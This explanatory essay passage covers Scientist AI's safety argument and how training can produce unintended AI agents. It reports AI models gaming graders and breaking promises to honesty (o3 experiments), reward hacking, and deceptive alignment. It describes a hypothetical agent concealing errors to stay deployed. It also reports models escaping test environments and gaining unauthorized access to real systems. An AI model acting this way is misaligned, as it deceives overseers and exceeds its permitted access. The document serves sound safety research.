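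The Predictor may still learn about the consequences of its forecasts. After the three months, the supplier can add records such as "the system forecast 200 vials, the pharmacists ordered 200 and the wards used 200" to the data for a new training run. The next Predictor can learn from these records that low forecasts lead to low use, but nothing in its training rewards it for causing low use.

Bengio and colleagues define the training process so that outcomes after release are not allowed to influence the selection of later Predictors. As in the marketplace for services, customers could unintentionally undo this restriction by always buying from the supplier whose Predictors have performed best since release. A developer can't easily stop its customers from comparing results.

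Consequence invariance can also be defined mathematically. Suppose two futures are equally likely given everything known so far, and they are swapped throughout. Consequence-invariant training treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike, so it cannot favor the one that brings about a particular future. A Predictor is itself consequence-invariant if the swap leaves its answers unchanged.

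Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line, where forecasting a move to the right makes that move more likely. Swapping left and right turns a push to the right at +3 into a push to the left at −3. A Predictor that drove the marker to +5 would have to push right at both places, so it cannot be consequence-invariant. But a Predictor that always drove the marker back to 0 would be consequence-invariant, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection this property offers depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this.

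### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Even training that rewards only accuracy might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it, with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit over the whole period of use, compared with a system that never answered. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

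All possible Predictors can be grouped into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. Before training, when a network's adjustable numbers are random, some share of the networks in each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

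Suppose that at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training raises this share by a factor of at most 1,000. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could raise the share by a factor of a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

After training, the dangerous share in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall share is an average across the bands, so it cannot exceed that bound either. The important question is whether C_bad and R_shell are both actually small.

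For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 healthy users would require it to approve 100 risky replies for each user, or 10,000 errors in total. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

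Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the same network produces all the estimates, so one mistaken belief, such as that it is harmless to discourage users from seeing their friends, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 held that belief, the dangerous share would be one in 100. They reply that a broad mistake would clash with other evidence and so tend to raise the loss. That is plausible for beliefs about which there is plenty of evidence, but less so for beliefs about rare harms.

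An appendix to the paper states the argument geometrically. In the simplest case, the Predictors in a band lie on the surface of a sphere with one dimension for each question, and a Predictor's position shows how its error is spread over the questions. Suppose there are a billion questions, of which 10,000 bear on the harm. A randomly placed Predictor has on average 0.001% of its squared error on those 10,000. By the paper's formula, the chance that it has 1% or more there is below e^−29,000,000. This bound assumes random placement. Bengio and colleagues accept that Predictors with errors concentrated on those questions can stop being rare if there are directions in which errors barely affect the loss and the harmful errors lie along them.

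C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training doesn't specifically search for dangerous Predictors, though it could still favour them by coincidence. For instance, if the networks that learned fastest also happened to underestimate rare events, training would favour networks that underestimate rare harms. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing versions of the Predictor with the same loss to see whether anything visible during training predicts which are dangerous.

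Nobody can calculate either number directly. If testers found many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band, that would refute the claim that R_shell is tiny, but finding none would not confirm it. Random sampling won't help much, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well, and the bands that matter most are those of well-trained networks.

### What the bound takes for granted

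Bengio and colleagues assume the limit on C_bad and argue informally that R_shell is small, so the theorem's conclusion depends on two plausible but unproven claims. Consequence-invariant training makes a small C_bad more likely but does not guarantee it, because the starting probabilities and the data must also be neutral. The argument fails if someone picks the data so that an honest reading of it leads to harm.

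Another assumption is that the harm check is good enough, which matters even if the Predictor is perfect. Releases that are each acceptable can together create an unacceptable risk. Suppose a harm has a 1% probability at first, and each of 50 releases adds 0.1 to its log-odds, well under a limit of 0.5 per release. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5 and the probability reaches about 60%. Designers would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each release.

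A reader who doubts the limit on C_bad can rely on a simpler result. As computing power grows toward infinity, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as a perfect Predictor behind the same harm check. But this result doesn't quantify the safety of a Predictor trained with the computing power people have.

### A hidden planner inside the network

An *inner optimiser* is a process within a network that searches for ways to reach a goal nobody put into the training objective. To predict people well, a model needs some grasp of how they plan, and its own computation might come to include planning towards a goal.

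In 2025, Bengio and colleagues answered a related worry, that a theory could fit the data and also carry a hidden agenda. An agenda that took ten extra bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before considering the data, and an elaborate agenda would take many more bits. Scheming would also use computation that the network needs for accurate prediction. But the probability penalty may be smaller than it looks, because a Predictor that understands deceitful people already contains much of what a deceitful planner needs, so the agenda itself might take only a few more bits.

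In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that dangerous errors must form a coordinated pattern, and that such patterns are rare whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. But an inner optimiser would coordinate its errors, so once a network contained one, 10,000 matching errors would be almost as likely as a single error. The argument therefore succeeds only if training rarely produces inner optimisers, and experiments would have to settle whether it does.

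### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but it does not settle which forecast to publish when several would come true.

Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate in advance. A forecast is consistent if the Predictor would still give it after accounting for its publication. At the hospital, where patients need between 270 and 330 vials and the pharmacists order whatever the forecast says, every forecast from 0 to 270 is consistent. The scaffold must then choose among them using written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

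That criterion would select 270, which is far better than 200 but still leaves a shortage in almost every month. A forecast of 330 would protect every patient, but it is inconsistent because the wards will usually use less. The hospital would do better to ask instead how many vials patients will *need*. A related remedy in the 2025 proposal is to have the model predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

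*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), an outside paper that its authors present as complementary to Scientist AI, also treats the existence of several consistent forecasts as a problem in the scaffold. It suggests expressing the harm estimate as a range. The scaffold could then compare the top of the range with the limit and release the answer, withhold it or refer the decision to someone else.

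### Knowledge that the answers leave out

A network may contain information that never appears in its answers. Extracting that information is called the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues offer the Explainer as a partial solution, because it has to state in ordinary language what a conclusion rests on and the Predictor has to give each statement a probability. A plausible but irrelevant explanation would make these probabilities inconsistent with one another, which training penalises.

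Proponents of the safety bound accept that some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words and so stay hidden. They think the bound still holds, because hidden knowledge does harm only through coordinated errors in the harm estimates. This defence depends on such errors being rare.

### Competition from systems that act

A safe Predictor would make little difference if everyone preferred systems that run experiments, search for information and adapt as they go. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold around the Predictor can do all this. It may search databases or run code, provided that it does so to answer the current question better and that the results are never used to train the Predictor to influence the world.

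The 2025 proposal's main example is scientific research, where the system generates competing theories and suggests experiments whose results would best tell them apart. People run the experiments and add the results to the data. This could work well where experiments are slow and the theories matter most. It is less suited to work that people and machines learn mainly by practice, such as negotiating with suppliers, because the design forbids the Predictor from learning by trial and error in the real world.

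The other proposed use, checking the actions of existing agents, has drawn outside criticism. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) applies theorems about filtering to Scientist AI and concludes that Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful agent. Someone might encode a request so that only the stronger agent can decode it. Bengio and colleagues had already said that the checking system must be at least as capable as the one it checks. The critics answer that if a trustworthy system is that capable, and probably costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted one.

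One reason for the proposed check is that other companies will have built untrusted agents anyway. The theorem is about screening requests, but the check can also examine each action, and an encoded request may lead to a plainly dangerous action. However, a check on actions must be capable enough to foresee their effects, so the critics are right that a simple guard that takes little compute is unlikely to be enough.

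### Misuse, honest error and agents built on top

The safety bound covers only harm from hidden goals in the Predictor, not misuse. A poisoner could use an honest Predictor to find a dose that a laboratory would miss, and the scaffold would stop this only if its designers had thought to include that kind of harm.

The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by gaps in the data. If two drugs interact dangerously and nothing in the data hints at it, the posterior gives the combination a low risk. Because the theorem measures danger by the posterior, a Predictor that approved the combination would count as safe.

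The theorem's largest exclusion is any agent built around the Predictor. Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt a service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold installs it if the risks are below set limits. This system is a deliberately built agent that contains a tool. People can at least inspect its written goal, but the theorem does not show that pursuing the goal is safe.

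Contextualization does not prevent this or remove the Predictor's ability to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle reproduce an ordinary language model's guesses about the next word, because it can be asked how likely a person is to write a given word next. They leave for later work whether Predictors that are safe separately remain safe when they interact.

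LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, acknowledges these exclusions and says that research on agentic extensions is under way. It also claims no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is fair for the Predictor's training target, since hiding a harm means departing from the posterior. It is less true of the finished system, because the system withholds some accurate answers and its developers must ignore evidence of how well each version performed in use.

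### From design to working system

No full-scale Scientist AI exists yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to check the actions of other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block any action that is too risky.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 it announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). Two months later Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada.

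The published experiments are further from the goal. LawZero lists a study in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell which sentence researchers had targeted when they disturbed the models' internal activity. Developers use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. This is relevant to how far we can trust tests of current models, but the study did not test the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had tried the methods for approximating the posterior only on narrow subjects with short theories.

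The first products may also differ from the system in the safety argument. The 2025 plan was to start by adapting an existing language model to check for harm, and to train a Predictor from scratch later. The 2026 argument applies only to a Predictor that has learned solely from contextualized data, so it would not cover a model that first learned by continuing human text, even if that model were useful for checking harm.

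Researchers could test consequence-invariant training before a full-scale system exists. They could build a small artificial world in which forecasts affect what happens, and train many Predictors there on fixed records. In half of the runs, they would also keep whichever versions had the best results after release. If the training works as intended, forecasts that steer the world should become common in the runs with this added selection and stay rare in the rest.

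## How could training produce an agent that nobody designed?

Developers choose a language model's training examples and how to score its answers. But very different computations inside the network can earn the same score, and developers mostly see only the resulting behaviour. Some of those computations might steer towards an outcome nobody intended.

Researchers have proposed four ways that training could produce an agent nobody designed. A model might adopt the goals of the people whose writing it imitates. Reinforcement learning might strengthen any behavior that gets results, including results the developers never wanted. A network might develop an internal planner with its own aim. A predictor might outperform its rivals by influencing the events it predicts. These mechanisms can work together, since nearly every commercial language model is trained with both imitation and reinforcement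 learning.

### Goals copied from human writing

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio tried to explain incidents in which AI agents had cheated on tasks, evaded detection and coordinated with one another. His explanation starts with pretraining. People wrote the training text while pursuing goals, so the patterns a model learns from it reflect those goals. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing, and a model that imitates this writing may reproduce them.

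The same could happen with more ordinary goals. A model's training text might include twenty years of emails between hospital purchasing managers and their finance departments. Managers get blamed when a drug runs out but rarely when they overstock, so they ask for larger reserves than they need and leave out figures that would weaken the request. A model that learns to predict these emails well also learns to write them. If a hospital asks it to draft next year's budget request, it may pad the figures, although neither the developer nor the hospital asked it to.

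Bengio and colleagues call such unplanned pursuit of goals *implicit agency*. They consider it the root cause of most worries about misalignment, which is behaviour that steers towards outcomes developers and users do not intend.

Imitation alone, though, gives a model many goals without making it keep to any of them. The same network will continue a machine's plea not to be switched off or the diary of a monk at peace with death, depending on which opening it is given. Imitation therefore explains where a behaviour comes from better than it explains why a model would persist with it across situations.

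Reinforcement learning can make some imitated behaviours persist, because it strengthens them while weakening others. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, uses a simple mathematical model to study how an AI's starting habits affect the results of reinforcement learning. One of its main ideas is a rich-get-richer effect, in which behaviours that start out more common are rewarded more often and so become more common still. For example, a pharmacist's purchasing model might respond to a late delivery either by telling the pharmacist or by quietly changing the delivery date in the records, and an automatic check might accept both. If the model tells the pharmacist in 90 of every 100 attempts and falsifies the records in the rest, honest reporting is rewarded nine times as often, and a modest preference inherited from human writing can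 become a fixed habit. If it had started out falsifying records in 90 of every 100 attempts, the same check could have made falsification the habit.

### Rewards for results

Bengio distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning in current models. Developers train models to reason by having them write a private chain of thought before solving problems with checkable answers. They train models to act by having them complete tasks with software tools or through conversations with people. In what Bengio calls alignment training, they reward whatever human raters, or models that imitate those raters, approve of.

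The rewards stop when training ends, but the network keeps the behaviour that earned them. Bengio therefore says such a system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. He compares this wording to saying that a plant seeks sunlight, and says his argument does not require the system to have experiences.

Training can give a model goals that nobody planned wherever the scoring differs from what the developers want. Flattery is the most familiar case. Raters often give higher scores to text that matches their views than to text that is true, so a model trained on their approval learns to agree with them. The model can then behave as though it had the goal of pleasing people, even if no developer set that goal.

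*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a way to calculate the effect for models that carry out tasks. It borrows a model of evolution in which copies of an agent survive each round only if they choose the action that the environment rewards. Every copy faces the same circumstances, so if all of them choose the unrewarded action, the lineage disappears.

The same reasoning applies to a purchasing agent whose next order would exceed a ward's budget. If people reward it for placing the order in 70% of such cases and for stopping to ask in the other 30%, the lineage's long-run growth depends on 0.7 × log *f* + 0.3 × log(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of copies that place the order. This is highest at *f* = 0.7, so selection by people preserves a tendency to stop. If an automatic scorer that checks only whether the order went through replaces them, the expression becomes log *f*, which is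 highest at *f* = 1. The surviving copies then always finish the task, even when any pharmacist would have told them to stop.

Unlike this model of evolution, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts one network over many separate attempts and tends to push it towards whichever action earns more reward on average. In the budget example, it might teach the agent to place every order even with human judges, unless the agent could tell the two kinds of case apart. With a scorer that checks only completion, both methods produce an agent that behaves as though its goal were to finish regardless of anything else, even though the developers' only mistake was an incomplete check.

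Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to obtain the solution to a test. OpenAI had deliberately built these models as agents, and only the goals they pursued along the way were unplanned.

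Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar explanation for incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards for testing. Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, which it described as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The calculation predicts the second fault in an agent that earns rewards only by finishing its task.

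Bengio extends the explanation to goals that are not part of any reward. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it help with almost any other goal, so a system that searches well for ways to succeed may find them useful. Several agents with overlapping goals can also do better by communicating. Larger models trained for longer search better, and he expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train them.

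He presents these ideas as hypotheses. They fit the incidents, but so would other explanations, such as badly worded instructions or imitation of the many stories in which hackers are heroes. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

### Siding with the grader

A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes two often confused ways a model can exploit its grader. *Reward hacking* means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers did not intend. *Reward-seeking* means working out what would earn high reward and doing that.

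A well-known boat-racing program learned to spin in circles collecting points. It hacked its reward without having any concept of a reward. A coding model might instead seek reward without hacking it. It could notice that it can fake a test result, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and write honest code only for that reason. Its developers would see only good behaviour.

A model that follows its developers' wishes and a model that follows its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI led models to believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

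Researchers gave two copies of a model extra training on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. The documents for one copy described a grader that prefers one style of code and developers who prefer another. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. If each copy wrote in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences rather than the developers'. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model had no example of the behaviour to copy.

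The swap fixed a problem that had ruined an earlier attempt. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models inferred that other parties shared them. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style might adopt that style because it assumed users liked it too. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, since a capable model might recognise a test and answer as it thought the testers wanted.

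They checked the method on three models deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, even on trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotes. When the documents set users, developers and a fictional European law against one another and left out the grader, the model's preferences among them changed little over the run. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, and not just to whatever it had last read.

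In another test, with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
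|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it in that condition would have thought training had improved it.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning to exploit particular tests had apparently made the model more inclined to follow graders on matters unrelated to cheating.

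The o3 results come from a single training run on coding tasks, without the safety training that a released product would receive. In the early version, both sets of invented documents had the side effect of reducing promise-breaking to well below its usual rate, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. Comparing the two sets still shows the direction of the grader's influence, but the exact percentages would probably differ with other documents.

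*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not turn every model into a reward-seeker. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the effect in o3 may have come from something particular to that model's training.

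Evidence also comes from models whose beliefs nobody had edited. Højmark and colleagues report that on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions from the o3 run reasoned openly about their graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Some of this reasoning may never appear in writing. They cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

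### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers train models on an ever wider range of tasks, partly to teach them general skills, but this could also make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

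In an invented example, training lasts 100 rounds, split evenly between two tasks. Each reward a strategy earns multiplies its weight, meaning how strongly the model favours it, by 1.1. A trick that works on only one task earns reward in 50 rounds, so its weight grows by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117. Working out what the grader wants succeeds on both tasks, so that strategy's weight grows by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800. If the trick starts with a weight of 1 and the other strategy with 0.001, they finish at about 117 and 14, so the model still favours the trick.

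If the same 100 rounds are spread over 20 tasks, each task gets five rounds, so the weight of a trick that works on only one task grows by a factor of 1.6. The strategy of working out what the grader wants still ends with a weight of about 14, which is now far higher than that of any trick.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post with a more careful toy model, found that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more variety it takes for that reasoning to dominate afterwards. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and the cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. So if reasoning that was ten times rarer needed three times as much variety to dominate, reasoning that was a hundred times rarer would need nine times as much.

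A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic probably works across many environments too, and arithmetic is not reward-seeking. The objection is right, and it limits the conclusions the toy models support. Varied training should favour every general strategy, including doing what the user asked. In the invented example, that strategy would also earn reward in all 100 rounds if the graders always rewarded what users wanted.

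Following the grader and following the user earn different rewards only when graders make mistakes. If the graders reward something other than what the user asked for in 20 of the 100 rounds, following the grader earns reward 20 more times, an advantage of 1.1^20, or nearly sevenfold. Training on varied tasks favors general strategies, and grading errors determine which one wins. A developer could therefore train on many tasks with less risk by spending more on checking the graders, but could not remove the risk completely without perfect graders. Even then, the two strategies would earn the same reward, and the model's starting habits would determine which one it followed.

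Training might also lead a model to pursue something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of goals, including getting reinforcement for each separate action and being deployed regardless of reward. A hospital's purchasing agent that aimed to stay deployed could fill orders flawlessly for years and then conceal a serious error, because the hospital might replace it after learning of the error. An experiment that changes only what a model believes about graders could miss this goal, unless the grader's verdict also determined whether the model stayed in use.

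### Planners inside the network

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the standard version of the worry about inner optimisers in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Their main analogy is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans, who make their own plans and often choose not to have children.

Training could favour a planner because it saves space. If a hospital stocks 30 drugs and each is either available or short, there are 2^30 situations, or more than a billion. No network could learn a separate response to each. A compact procedure that generates several possible drug orders, compares them and picks the best would handle every situation. Hubinger and colleagues expected such procedures to appear where tasks are varied and training favours compact solutions.

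Such a procedure needs some standard for what counts as best, and training tests that standard only in the situations it includes. Suppose the cheapest supplier was also the most punctual in every training case. A planner that minimises cost and a planner that minimises delay would then place the same orders and earn the same scores. Their orders would differ only once a cheap but unreliable supplier entered the market, and by then the hospital might be depending on the system.

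Goals do go wrong in this way in small experiments. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of tasks and then observed them in over 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. The most prominent features of the training environments drove what the agents did in the new ones. Developers may therefore be able to predict where a goal will go wrong, at least in small environments where they can list the prominent features.

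But an agent that runs to the right may have only a fixed habit, not a planner that compares alternatives. Arghal and colleagues came closer to finding a planner in their maze experiment. Their probes recovered plans several steps long from inside a language model, though the researchers had supplied the goal. Nobody has yet shown that a large language model contains a planner with a lasting goal that came from neither its instructions nor its reward.

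Hubinger and colleagues also described a planner that understands it is in training and behaves well so that training leaves its goal unchanged. They called this *deceptive alignment*. The late version of o3 was similar in that its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but it may have had no further goal in following the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately left this open, because a model that values approval for its own sake and a model that uses approval to protect another goal would react to their documents in the same way.

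### Forecasts that change what happens

A predictor can acquire a goal nobody planned, even if it is never rewarded for carrying out tasks. The hospital's antibiotic forecaster acquired one, and it made its predictions come true by keeping orders low. A forecaster that issues warnings can make its predictions come true by alarming people.

Suppose a forecaster announces each week how likely an insulin shortage is in its region. If it announces 50%, hospitals carry on as usual and there is a shortage in half of those weeks. If it announces 90%, hospitals hoard insulin, which makes a shortage 90% likely.

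The supplier scores forecasts by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A lower loss is better. The expected losses are

announcing 50%: −0.5 × ln 0.5 − 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69

announcing 90%: −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

Both forecasts are accurate in that shortages occur exactly as often as predicted. The alarming forecast scores better because an event that happens nine times in ten is easier to predict than one that happens half the time. Scoring forecasts by outcomes therefore favours the one that causes shortages.

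The scoring doesn't favor shortages as such. A forecast of 10% that calmed hospitals and reduced the true chance to 10% would also have an expected loss of 0.33. But in this market only an alarming forecast makes the outcome more predictable, because worried hospitals can empty a wholesaler's shelves in an afternoon, while reassuring them doesn't increase the supply of insulin. If the forecaster announced 10% and the true chance stayed at 50%, its expected loss would be 1.20, the worst of the three.

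If the supplier tries the two versions for a year in similar regions, luck will rarely make the alarming version look worse. The version that announces 50% has a loss of 0.69 every week, with or without a shortage. The alarming version does worse over the year only if its region goes without a shortage in at least 14 of the 52 weeks, when about five would be normal. If the weeks are independent, the chance of 14 or more is less than one in 2,000.

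Whether training selects for influence depends heavily on how the supplier uses the results. Many training procedures take the recorded outcomes as given and adjust the forecaster towards them. If a forecaster announces 50% and shortages occur in half of all weeks, its forecasts already match the records, so these procedures don't change it, even though announcing 90% would score better. The supplier does select for influence when it compares the live results of different versions and keeps the best, which consequence-invariant training would rule out.

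Adjusting the forecaster to match the records can still create a harmful feedback loop. If announcing a 50% chance of a shortage worried a few hospitals and raised the chance to 55%, the next version would learn to announce 55%, which might raise the chance to 60%. Forecasts and shortages could rise together for months. The forecaster would have no goal of causing shortages, since it would lower its forecasts just as readily if the records showed fewer of them, but patients would still go without insulin.

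A version that always announces 90% is barely an agent either, because the supplier's selection alone determined its effect on hospitals. The word "agent" better fits a capable model that has learned how hospitals react. Such a model could give mild warnings to nervous hospitals and strong ones to calm hospitals, and adjust both as hospitals grew wiser, always in the direction that made shortages easier to predict. We could then anticipate its behaviour better by assuming that it was trying to make shortages predictable than by assuming that it was only reporting the risk.

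The o3 experiments involved models that their developers were already training to act, so the case that a pure forecaster would become an agent rests far more on arithmetic like this. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the forecasts strongly influence events, that the supplier chooses among versions by their results in real use, and that at least one of those versions exploits the influence. A system that forecasts next week's weather doesn't meet the first condition, but one that advises every hospital in a region could meet all three.

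### Whose goals are they?

Some critics doubt that any of this amounts to agency. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) starts with a machine that tosses two coins, one to determine whether it will trade on inside information and the other to determine whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the machine reports that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks deceitful, but nothing in the machine chose the concealment for its effect on anyone.

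Shkolnikov therefore asks for evidence in stages. A misleading answer may be an accident of the random sampling that language models use to choose words. Even if the model does favour the false answer, it may do so for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. One test compares two falsehoods. A model that made an illegal trade can protect its gains by denying it, but a model that made no trade gains nothing by confessing to one. If the model is responding to the advantage, it should favour the first falsehood but not the second. In guessing games and simulated stock trading with two families of open models, some behaviour that looked deceptive turned out not to be a response to advantage. In other tests, what the recipient knew did affect how strongly the model favoured a misleading answer.

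The last stage concerns where the strategy came from. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person who reads out a misleading script, and argues that an objective does not become the model's own just because the prompt or training supplied it. In one experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider's tip and hid this from a fictional superior. The researchers had not told it to lie, but they had supplied the role, the tip and the pressure to perform.

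The o3 experiment addresses much of this criticism. Højmark and colleagues ran each condition of the promise test about 300 times, so chance cannot explain a 78-point difference. When they reversed the model's beliefs about who wanted what, its behaviour reversed too. Their documents gave the model those beliefs, but not its tendency to side with the grader, which grew during reinforcement learning.

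Shkolnikov could reply that training still supplied the tendency. It did, but by that standard no trained system could have a goal of its own, and people might not either, since evolution and upbringing supplied many of their goals. To be an unplanned agent, a system only has to behave as though it were pursuing a goal that its designers did not specify, and nobody at OpenAI specified that o3 should break promises in order to satisfy a grader. Knowing where a tendency came from still helps in fixing it. A hospital can rewrite a prompt that encourages concealment, but if the tendency comes from training, the supplier has to change the training.

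The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues more broadly in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) that the claim of machine autonomy rests on little more than laboratory anecdotes. Højmark and colleagues have since provided a controlled comparison. This is better evidence than an anecdote, but it still comes from a laboratory and did not replicate on Olmo. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents reached real computer systems outside the laboratory, although both began as tests.

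Mueller's doubt about autonomy has held up better than his doubt about the evidence. In those incidents, people set the task and the models found means that nobody wanted. That is dangerous, but a model would depart further from its instructions if it abandoned the task for a project of its own. Bengio writes that agents have also coordinated towards goals that nobody specified, such as launching cyberattacks. To answer Mueller fully, investigators would have to show that those goals did not arise from an assigned task.

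## Why do companies build agents on purpose?

OpenAI built the models that broke into Hugging Face to act on their own, and its competitors build such systems too. Gwern explained in 2016 why companies would want to, in an essay that answers Karnofsky's idea that advanced AI could remain a tool. The argument has four steps:

1. People use AI because they want results. A driver wants to be at the destination, and good directions are only a means of getting there.
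2. A system that waits for people to approve its actions is slower than one that doesn't. The faster the system becomes, the more of the total delay comes from the people.
3. A system that can act also learns better, because it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to try.
4. Agents will therefore beat tools at both acting and thinking, and anyone who uses only tools will fall behind competitors who use agents.

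This argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The economic claim is that agents get more done because they don't wait for people. The claim about intelligence is that acting makes a system smarter.

### The cost of waiting for people

The economic claim relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. Suppose a hospital's purchasing program needs 90 minutes to prepare an order and a pharmacist needs 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check would save a tenth of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If a better program prepares the order in one minute, the check takes 10 of the 11 minutes, and dropping it makes the process 11 times as fast. The pharmacist works as well as before, but the hospital is now much more tempted to drop the check.

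People can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where players compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, players left most of the moves to them and picked among their suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

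A company can gain from agency even when its product still looks like a list of suggestions, as YouTube's does. YouTube's software used to predict which video a user would watch next. Google then used reinforcement learning to train it to account for the later effects of each recommendation. The researcher who led this work said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state," and called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

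The value of speed depends on the work. A hospital that places orders once a month gains little by saving ten minutes, and Drexler pointed out that governments take years to revise a nuclear strategy. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

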